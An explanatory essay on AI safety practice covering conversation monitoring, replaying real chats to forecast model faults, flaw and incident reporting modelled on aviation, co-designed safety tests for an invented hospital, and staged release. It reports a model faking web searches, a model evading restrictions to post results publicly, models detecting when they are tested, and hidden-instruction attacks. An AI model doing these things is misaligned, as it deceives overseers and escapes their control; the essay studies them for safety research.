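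Clio can also produce research questions directly. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each group of conversations was, and compared the ratings with how often Anthropic's automatic safety filters had flagged the group. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to faults in the filters. The filters flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster does. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. These disagreements show researchers who want to improve the filters what to study and where to find examples.

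However, Clio would be unlikely to catch the sofa refund. Its published results exclude business customers, including all API users, although Anthropic's safety investigations cover some API traffic. Clio also looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is a poor way to find a rare failure. And nothing in the sofa conversation shows that the shop's refund policy differs from the one the assistant described, so a model reading it would be unlikely to detect the mistake.

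### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can also use old conversations to test a model before releasing it. OpenAI described an early version of this method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested its successor, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details first.

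OpenAI, for example, forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave by taking users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cutting each one off after a user message, and having GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Other models searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. After the release, OpenAI ran the same count on GPT-5.4's real conversations to check the forecast.

The method could have caught at least one fault that OpenAI had missed. GPT-5.1 had a habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues applied the method to the period before GPT-5.1's release and found that it would have exposed the habit in time. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common fault that they already knew about.

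The forecasts had mixed success. When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's existing tests were right in seven of the 13, but they were not designed for forecasting. OpenAI builds them from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than the simpler method of assuming that every fault would stay exactly as common as before, largely because many of the rates barely moved. The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software.

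Replaying conversations reduced evaluation awareness much more. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test.

| Type of transcript | Share classified as a test | Share in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
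| Traditional alignment tests | About 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% |

These results suggest that a developer can avoid most of the problem by using questions written by real users. But the copy of GPT-5.2 seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording. A more capable model might detect subtler ones, such as references to events several months old.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They then asked a judging model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to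 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

Simulations are still likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The main study also left out business customers and API traffic, so it doesn't cover the furniture shop either.

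Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method with public data. Williams and colleagues tested this on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims without access to its logs.

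### Reports from outside the developer

For people who find a fault in their own product or by probing a model, one place to report it is the AI Incident Database, which takes public submissions and relies heavily on news stories. No developer controls it, so it can preserve cases that a company would prefer to forget. But news stories rarely give the model's version or the instructions it was given, so the database is better for showing that a kind of harm happens than for helping anyone reproduce it.

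A flaw report describes a weakness that others can reproduce, ideally before it has hurt anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers handle these reports the way software companies handle security flaws. It recommends a standard report form, programmes at developers that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. Sharing reports makes sense because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, so telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

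The comparison with software security is imperfect. A programmer can often fix a security hole by changing a few lines of code, then check that it is gone. Retraining a model may make a flaw rarer without removing it, so it is harder to decide when the details are safe to publish. Security programmes also attract people who enjoy breaking things. The shop employee wasn't looking for a flaw and may not think of a wrong refund as one, so she needs a channel meant for people who run into problems while doing their jobs.

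### Aviation's confidential reporting system

American aviation has had a channel like that for 50 years. In October 1974, pilots at United Airlines told their company about a dangerous incident, but according to NASA (2021) there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. That December, a TWA flight crashed in an accident that the United incident had foreshadowed. AOPA, a pilots' association, says instead that United did report the incident, but that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it didn't know what to do with the information.

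The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that punishes them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, and the reports go to NASA, which has no power to penalise anyone.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report an accidental violation or a situation that worried them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the event within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify. Legal protections also bar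 the FAA from asking for the reporter's identity and NASA from revealing it.

Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original. The programme's director told the NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

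By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but organisations often do. After an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The reports also feed a public database, a monthly newsletter and research studies. The programme's director credits them with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

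Much of this would suit AI. A reporting body for AI should be independent of regulators, as NASA's is, and of developers, because a deployer may hesitate to criticise the company it depends on for its model. It should accept near misses. Analysts who can call the reporter back would be especially valuable, because a shop's first report is likely to leave out a lot. They could also notice when 40 shops have each reported one strange refund.

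Immunity is harder to transfer. Pilots badly want immunity from the FAA because it can suspend their licences, but the shop employee has no licence to lose. She is more likely to fear her employer, or a contract that forbids her to share customers' conversations, and a regulator's promise would not remove either worry. Legal protection for researchers who probe models wouldn't necessarily cover her either.

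A reporting system for AI should also keep more of each report than NASA does. Researchers can rerun a model thousands of times, which nobody can do with a flight, but they need the instructions, the tool results and the model version, which would be lost if the original report were destroyed. Analysts would have to remove the customer's details and keep the technical ones, and the developer would have to keep the old model available long enough for someone to test it.

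Even a successful reporting system could not show how common a failure is. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports, because reporting is voluntary. Forty reports of strange refunds could come from 50 failures or 50,000. To find out how many there were, researchers would have to search the conversations themselves, and they would need access from the developers and deployers who hold them.

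## Designing safety research together with practitioners

When a shop or a hospital reports a failure, researchers still decide whether to study it and what counts as a failure. Co-design, also called participatory design, gives some of those decisions to the people who will use or be affected by what the research produces, such as a test, a checklist or a monitoring tool.

### Scandinavian origins

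Co-design began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and many workers feared for their skills and jobs. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study the planning and control systems its members would have to use. Nygaard's team first planned to write reports for the union, but later helped local branches investigate the systems in their own workplaces instead. Unions went on to negotiate agreements that gave workers a say over new technology.

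In the 1980s, Swedish and Danish researchers in the Utopia project worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers found it hard to judge a system from a technical description, so the researchers built mock-ups out of cardboard and paper. The typographers acted out their work with the mock-ups and could point out mistakes before anyone had written the software.

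These workers had union support and, in Norway and Sweden, laws that strengthened their position. A nurse or software tester usually joins an AI study as an individual, and her employer may decide whether she can take part.

### Consulting people, working with them and sharing decisions

Researchers use "participation" for very different arrangements. In consultation, they ask practitioners for their views and then decide on their own. In collaboration, practitioners help make the test or tool, but the researchers or their employer make the final decisions. When the two sides share decisions, practitioners can change the research question or stop the project. A disagreement usually reveals which arrangement applies. If nurses say that a planned test misses the real danger and the researchers run it anyway, the researchers have only consulted them.

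Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a company points to the people it involved to make a product look legitimate. They also note that huge numbers of people already contribute to AI by labelling data, often without recognition. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, also see a risk that companies will co-opt participation, and want projects to settle who should benefit from it. Both criticisms apply most strongly to projects that call themselves co-design but only consult participants.

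Consultation is still the right choice for some safety work. Researchers who need only a ward nurse's opinion on a narrow point can ask for it, as long as they don't claim that she is helping to run the study.

### An invented example: a hospital's note summariser

Suppose a hospital plans to introduce an AI assistant that reads a patient's notes and writes a one-page summary for the doctor on the next shift. The hospital, its staff and all the results in this example are invented.

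A group of safety researchers already has a test in which the assistant summarises 500 notes with the names removed, and a second model checks whether every statement in each summary appears in the original note. The assistant scores 98%. This is a reasonable test for made-up facts, but a summary with 20 correct statements would score 100% even if it left out the patient's penicillin allergy.

The researchers recruit people who know the ward to help redesign the test: two doctors, two nurses, a pharmacist, a ward clerk, someone from the IT help desk and two former patients. They pay everyone and ask the hospital to release staff from their shifts, because otherwise only enthusiasts and managers would come.

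This step is difficult in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry try to make AI systems safe, fair and accountable. It found that outside experts are expensive, and that doctors and pharmacists rarely have time for several sessions. Every healthcare study in the review also reported that privacy rules made it hard to share a company's internal data with clinicians. In the invented hospital, the researchers avoid part of that problem by working on the hospital's own computers, so no patient data leaves the building.

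The researchers then spend several shifts on the ward. They notice that the incoming doctor reads the top few lines of the summary while walking to the first bed. They also notice that the assistant runs at six in the evening, but some blood results arrive at seven. Nobody had mentioned either fact in a planning meeting because the staff took both for granted. Published studies rarely use this kind of observation. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and question them as they do it.

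The researchers came to study invented facts, but the pharmacist is more worried about medicines that a doctor has stopped. Staff copy old notes forward, so the stopped medicines stay in the text. The group makes this its main problem. The researchers also argue for studying referral letters that contain hidden instructions to the assistant. Nobody on the ward has seen such a letter, but the group agrees to include the problem.

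Choosing the problem also means choosing how to measure it, which practitioners find difficult even on their own products. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) draws on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners were designing tests of whether systems work equally well for different groups, and they had trouble choosing performance measures and identifying the people most directly affected.

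In workshops over three afternoons, the group writes test cases and a marking guide. A doctor wants the summary to leave out a blood-pressure tablet that the patient stopped taking last year, but the pharmacist wants it mentioned because it caused a bad reaction. The researchers record both opinions instead of averaging them, and the group agrees that summaries should leave out stopped medicines unless they caused harm.

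The group tries a prototype of the new test on 200 patient records. In 18 of them (9%), the assistant lists a stopped medicine as current. The original test had marked all these statements correct because each appears somewhere in the notes.

In a two-week trial, the assistant writes summaries for real patients, but doctors work as usual without seeing them. The pharmacist compares a sample with the current prescription charts. She finds that the assistant sometimes ignores everything from the first ward when a patient has moved between wards, a fault the workshops had missed.

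The group then revises the test. It adds cases about transfers and shortens the marking guide, because no pharmacist would have kept using one that took 15 minutes per summary. The researchers also add an exercise in which doctors get a summary and two minutes to decide on a prescription, since night doctors often act on a summary without opening the full record. With this exercise, the test covers the doctor and the assistant together.

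| Contributor | What they know | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | They read only the first lines at a busy handover | Critical facts must appear near the top |
| Nurses | Which omissions are dangerous overnight, such as an allergy or trouble swallowing | A missing critical fact counts as a serious error |
| Pharmacist | Old notes still list stopped medicines | Markers use the current prescription chart as well as the notes |
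| Ward clerk | Some patients have two records | The test includes duplicate and incomplete records |
| IT help desk | Blood results can arrive after the assistant has run | The test includes records that change after the summary |
| Former patients | An old, unfair remark can follow a patient for years | Markers look for outdated or prejudicial descriptions |
| Safety researchers | How to vary cases, keep some out of training and estimate error; how hidden instructions work | The test has enough varied cases to measure a rate, and includes an attack |

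The former patients are there because patients never use the assistant but have the most to lose from it. One of them notices that a summary calls a patient "drug-seeking", a remark one doctor made nine years earlier. The staff had passed over it because the assistant had copied the notes accurately. Many projects leave out people who are affected by a system but don't use it, and users can't reliably speak for them. Deng and colleagues describe a survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the general public was more likely to put safety and privacy first. Two former patients can't represent all of the hospital's patients either, so the researchers should treat their comments as leads to follow up.

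Once doctors start using the assistant, someone has to measure whether patients are safer. Most published co-design studies have stopped before this point.

### What practitioners change

Checklists are a good place to look for the effects of co-design, because other industries have tried checklists without it. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how aircraft manufacturers often wrote pilots' checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items that seemed redundant or combined several into one. A series of airliner crashes in the 1980s led to a research programme on the misuse of checklists. In surgery, some surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

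Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design an AI fairness checklist that people would use. They began with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness problems. They showed the interviewees a surgical checklist but no AI one, which presumably avoided steering their answers. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist covering six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch, with six to 14 items for each stage.

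They then held 27 workshops in two rounds, with 38 practitioners in total. In the first round, participants stuck notes beside checklist items they wanted to change, add or remove, and coloured dots beside items that would be especially easy or hard for their team. The researchers made storyboards from participants' accounts of how a team might use the checklist, and discussed them with participants in the second round. In one storyboard, a product manager adapts a general checklist to her team and makes sure people use it.

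The practitioners said that fairness work at their companies often depended on a few committed individuals. They thought a checklist could give those people formal backing, but only if it fitted the team's existing work and the company's culture supported it. A list of yes-or-no questions would do little to help someone whose manager wants every box ticked quickly. Madaio and colleagues prefer the model of structural engineering, where engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks.

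The process was a collaboration in the sense used above. Practitioners could rewrite any item, but the researchers had chosen the subject and written the first draft. That seems a fair division of work for a general checklist, which each team has to adapt anyway. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, studies how teams adapt general-purpose resources, which can be too vague to use. According to Deng and colleagues' review, the data scientists and product managers in the follow-up rewrote items and built them into their existing tools. Another hospital could adapt the invented test in the same way, keeping many of the cases but repeating the observation on its own wards.

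Co-design can also stop researchers from building tools nobody wants. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed a tool that helps people foresee harms while writing prompts for AI applications. They first spent an hour with each of ten Google employees, who brought prompts they had recently written, tried rough prototypes and rated 15 design ideas from 1 to 5. Three of the four employees with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms when writing prompts, but none of the six without it did.

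The employees rated the ability to edit a list of possible uses at 4.2, incidents related to their own application at 3.3, and a feed of the latest AI incidents at 2.4. These differences are weak evidence because they come from ten people at one company, but the order makes sense, since news about a self-driving car is little help to someone building a translator. The finished tool picks out news reports from the AI Incident Database that resemble the user's application. It also uses a language model to suggest uses, people who might be affected and possible harms, all of which the user can edit.

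### What employers allow practitioners to say

Practitioners may know about a failure that their employer would rather keep quiet. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem when recruiting for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, for which they wanted to talk to people who had asked users to help find harmful behaviour in their companies' AI products. Of 25 people who filled in a screening form, 18 qualified and 12, from nine companies, took part. The researchers note that practitioners are often wary of such studies because taking part may mean admitting flaws that the company has not made public.

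Each participant gave an interview of up to an hour. All but one then spent up to 45 minutes redesigning three drafts: a report of what users had found, a company-controlled process for finding problems, and a user-controlled one. The researchers had planned to hold the interview and the design work in separate sessions, but combined them after the first five participants, one of whom had been too busy to return.

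The participants had turned to users because testing by their own teams missed too much. One team's model predicted who might donate to an institution. After talking to donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database favoured wealthy white people, and it rethought the problem the model was meant to solve. Another team had used fictional profiles to imagine its users, but the profiles contained only what the team already believed.

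Users' reports also need different handling from ordinary data. In routine labelling, a company may discard the answers of someone who disagrees with everybody else. But one participant pointed out that when looking for harm, the person who disagrees may be the only one who recognises the problem. The former patient in the hospital example was in that position, and a majority vote would have overruled her.

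Companies did not always welcome what users found. All 12 participants said they needed clear numbers to persuade colleagues and managers. A product manager told one participant, who had only "a complex story" to offer, that she was being "distracting and counterproductive". Six worried about bad publicity, and one said the report they were designing would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". The process that users controlled also let people conclude that a product should not exist, and a company is unlikely to ask them whether it should.

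Deng and colleagues protected participants by removing identifying details about people, teams and companies, and by letting them skip questions. But the six who qualified and didn't take part may have had more to hide, or stricter employers, so published accounts of co-design could make companies look more open than they are. In the invented hospital, the researchers could reduce this problem by interviewing staff without their managers. They could also agree with the hospital in writing, before they start, that it can remove patients' details from the results but can't suppress an unwelcome finding.

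### Tests that computer scientists write alone

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave, and researchers often do it with a ready-made set of hostile prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such sets. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from another field. One thought the field needed such experts because a machine can't reliably judge whether instructions for making poison gas would work.

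Without that help, the interviewees often had to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. One struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from an existing prompt set because he disagreed with their labels. A third was building a set about social stigmas, and his team kept the ones that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing sets and so adopted their creators' ideas of harm.

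The test sets also tended to leave out how the model would be used. Nineteen interviewees tested single questions and answers, though a model that refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions may give them at the end of a longer conversation. Few considered who would be using the model. A test built this way for the hospital might include many attempts to extract dangerous medical advice but nothing about a tired doctor who trusts an outdated summary.

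This study is weak evidence of what large developers do. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, although the researchers invited 16 people from industry. Developers bring in specialists for some hazards, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology. The interviews are more relevant to the public prompt datasets that other researchers download and build on. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend defining risks with domain experts and particular user groups, such as children and older people. They also cite Delgado and colleagues, who found that participatory projects tend to consult people without giving them power over decisions.

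A larger group can also set priorities for a whole field. The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety met in San Francisco in November 2024, after six weeks of preparation by more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Its working groups drew up a research agenda for the safety of openly available models. The priorities include better content filters, safeguards for agents, broader lists of harms, and more input from the people affected. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the convening, notes that the communities most affected by AI lack ways to take part. An agenda like this can combine knowledge from engineers at many organisations, but it can't replace observation in a particular workplace.

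### Late involvement and small samples

Companies have started to involve users more often. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed show little sign of this before 2022, but since 2023 researchers have described users helping to test products and look for unusual failures. Most of this contact is indirect, through staff who specialise in user research. It usually comes after the team has settled a product's main features, so users can report problems but have little influence over what the company builds.

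Commercial motives may explain part of the delay. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. The documents recommend participation for reasons such as sharing power and anticipating risks, while companies mostly practise it to serve customers and comply with rules. A company may therefore ask users what they would pay for and count that as participation, without learning anything about safety.

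Involving practitioners late can still uncover faults, as the two-week hospital trial did. But if the hospital had consulted its staff only after buying the assistant, they could have asked for better wording at the top of the summary, though probably not for a system that waits for the blood results. Deng and colleagues recommend dedicated staff, budgets and procedures for outside participants. Teams need the money before they choose a problem, which is awkward for research funders who expect a finished plan in the application. These funders could first pay for a short observation phase.

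Small samples are a more manageable weakness than they look when researchers use them to discover problems. The workshop studies in the review had 12 participants on average. If 20% of a hospital's staff know about a fault and would mention it, there is a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) that at least one of 12 randomly chosen staff will bring it up. If only 2% would, the chance falls to 22% (1 − 0.98^12). Twelve people can reveal most of the widely known problems, but they will miss many that only a few colleagues have seen. Real volunteers also aren't a random sample, and workshops, like voluntary incident reports, can't show how often a problem occurs.

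The published research also covers the newest systems poorly. Deng and colleagues included papers published up to August 2025, but most concern older kinds of machine learning in Western countries. They call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where commercial pressure and the pace of work may differ.

### Whether products fail less often

None of the co-design studies described here measured whether a product failed less often in use. Among the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 19 proposed something tailored to a particular application, field or stage of development, and researchers had designed many of these with practitioners. Deng and colleagues praise such tools for fitting people's work. For example, developers and compliance specialists helped design a form for assessing an AI system's impact and found it practical. But only two of the 161 studies ran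 a controlled experiment, so this literature could hardly show an effect on failures even if there were one.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people at Google. Each participant first spent ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. The researchers then randomly gave each of them the full version of Farsight, a simpler version, or a guide that combined existing advice on foreseeing harms, to help them examine a second application. Finally, the participants spent ten minutes on an article summariser without help.

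| Help received (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Simpler version of Farsight | +3.00 |
| Existing guide | −0.14 |

The two Farsight groups clearly learned something, and practice alone can't explain it because the third group had the same practice. It is less clear whether the Farsight groups learned to foresee the harms that matter. Seven raters, who didn't know which tool each participant had used, judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and the average ratings stayed about the same. The raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

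Co-design may not have caused the improvement either. Farsight is interactive software that generates suggestions, while the guide was a written document, so the tools differed in much more than how the researchers had designed them. Isolating the effect of co-design would require comparing Farsight with similar software built without the ten employees. Farsight also doesn't help people fix the harms they list.

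The closest evidence of a practical benefit comes from medicine. Madaio and colleagues cite research by Borchard and colleagues, who found that staff used surgical checklists more, and that the checklists worked better, when the people concerned had helped design and introduce them. Surgery is easier to study than AI products because teams repeat the same operations and hospitals record what happens to patients, while an AI product may change several times before researchers finish counting its failures.

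The invented hospital could run the missing experiment. Its supplier would prepare two versions of the assistant, one corrected using the researchers' original test and the other using the co-designed test. The hospital would randomly assign summaries to the two versions, and pharmacists who didn't know which version wrote each summary would check them before any doctor relied on them. Suppose the first version makes a serious medication error in 2% of summaries and the second in 1%. The researchers would need about 2,300 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per summary, the checking would take pharmacists almost 400 hours.

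A cheaper study would keep both tests unchanged for six months. The researchers would then collect the serious errors staff had found in real use and count how many each test would have caught. This would somewhat favour the co-designed test, because the staff who helped write it would also report the errors. Having outside pharmacists check a random sample of summaries would reduce that bias.

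## Should the developer that builds a model also ship it?

A developer that sells its model gets reports, though incomplete ones, from customers such as shops and hospitals about faults it would not have found alone. OpenAI follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases gradually more capable models, watches how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next. Developers also argue that sales fund the expensive models that safety researchers need to study, and that a steady series of releases gives society time to adapt. Critics reply that sales also distort the decision about when a model is ready.

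### The developers' reasons

The first reason, given in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, is that OpenAI thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. It used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. If that were so, today's models would teach us little about the one that matters, and it would make sense to treat even weak models with great caution. *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that practice on weaker systems leaves fewer situations in which people have only one chance to get things right.

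Thinking Machines Lab, a developer founded by former OpenAI staff, makes a similar case for "research and product co-design", which means developing research and products together. The company says products keep its researchers grounded in reality and direct them to the most important problems. It also expects methods developed for current models, such as monitoring after release, to yield lessons for more capable ones.

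Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for building frontier models, which is separate from selling them. Anthropic thinks that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models. Access through an API isn't enough for this research, because researchers need to retrain models and examine their internals.

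Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, that commercial success "allows us to do research on frontier models" and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

OpenAI argues in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are relatively low. It also says in *Our approach to AI safety* that first-hand experience with AI has helped bring people into the debate.

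A developer could get feedback from testers who pay nothing and money from investors who never use the model, so the three reasons don't depend on one another.

### Feedback without a public release

OpenAI has supplied the best evidence that a developer can learn from use before shipping a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored it. The model soon misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. In one internal trial, OpenAI told it to share its results only on the company's chat system, but it spent about an hour getting round its restrictions and published the results on a public website.

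OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. It then restored limited internal access. The company gives no counts, and it designed the safeguards and judged their results itself.

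OpenAI presents this episode as support for iterative deployment. It does support the claim that using a model reveals what tests miss, but nobody outside the company was using this one, so OpenAI learned these lessons from internal deployment, without shipping the model.

Staff are unusual users because they write a lot of code and rarely ask about things like refunds. A developer can widen the group in steps to include selected businesses, researchers and members of the public. If 10,000 outside users each had 20 conversations a day, a fault that affects one in 100,000 conversations would occur about twice a day. The group might still include few children and very few fraudsters, so some faults would appear only after a full release. A trial also helps only if somebody looks for the right problem, which OpenAI failed to do in its small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

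In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and released a smaller one. It now cites that decision as an example of outsized caution. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees and argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Fortune (2025) reported his larger worry that this new account leads OpenAI to favour releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

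Brundage worries about the burden of proof. Suppose two developers each find no serious fault in a model's first 1,000 conversations with outside users. One widens access unless it finds a problem, so it goes ahead. The other widens access only with good evidence of safety, and 1,000 conversations may be far too few for that. Both could honestly say they practise iterative deployment. OpenAI leaves room for the stricter rule. It says it may in future limit a risky model to trusted users or a constrained setting, or release technologies the model has developed instead of the model itself.

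A developer could also leave shipping to other companies, but this would probably combine the disadvantages of both arrangements. Reports of faults would have to come through the deployers, as the furniture shop's refund report did, and might not reach the developer. The developer would also still earn licence fees sooner by releasing the model sooner. A fixed fee, owed even if the model failed its safety tests, would remove most of that incentive, but few deployers would agree to pay it.

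| Arrangement | Whose use the developer can study | Source of money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Investors or grants | Staff resemble few outside users |
| Selected outside users | Invited businesses, researchers and volunteers | Investors, plus some fees | Few attackers and vulnerable people |
| Separate deployers | Whatever the deployers pass on | Licence fees | Reports get lost, and fees still reward early release |
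| Public release | Almost everyone | Subscriptions and API fees | Many people are exposed before anyone knows the rarer faults |

The need for feedback is therefore a strong argument for staged access and a much weaker one for releasing a model to everybody as soon as it passes its tests.

### Paying for frontier research

Not all safety research needs a frontier model. Anthropic's 2023 plans included training small models to behave deceptively, because small models are too weak to do much harm. But a researcher who wants to know whether a safeguard works on the newest model has to test it on that model, which someone has to pay to train.

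Governments could in principle pay to train leading models. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that training one still cost far less than the publicly funded Hubble Space Telescope or Large Hadron Collider. In the same essay, it expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold in five years, so public funding may have been much more realistic then than it is now.

Private investors have given Safe Superintelligence about $8 billion, and Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reports that Nvidia also promised the company access to its newest computing platform. Safe Superintelligence got this support with nothing to sell, but a company with customers can raise far more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation in its latest funding round at $1.25 trillion,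 so 1% of OpenAI is worth $12.5 billion, more than Safe Superintelligence has raised in total. Investors also want their money back eventually, so relying on them only postpones commercial pressure.

A developer that wants to train frontier models year after year probably needs revenue, but it doesn't have to sell each new model immediately. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began selling Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A developer could routinely sell last year's model while it studies this year's, though it would lose customers to any rival that sold its newest model.

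Anthropic has since moved to the front of the market and now competes to sell the most capable model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, before it launched Claude 3 Opus and others that it described as advancing the frontier. Outsiders can't easily check what impression the leaders gave in private conversations.

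Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be among the leaders. But any developer can claim to be focused on safety, and by joining the race it may make powerful AI come sooner. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, which he expects to favour acceleration. He also finds nothing on how Anthropic's actions would affect other developers. The essay acknowledges the danger of speeding up dangerous technology, but presents it as a balance for the company to strike and gives little explanation of why the company's own interests wouldn't skew its judgment.

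### Time for society to adapt

People did learn a lot about AI from using ChatGPT, and a technical paper probably wouldn't have had the same effect. But adaptation takes time, and only eleven weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. Schools can't rewrite their exams that quickly, and parliaments take even longer to change laws. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI itself calls for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that society's resilience, safety and alignment can keep pace. This suggests that gradual release alone might not give society enough time to adapt.

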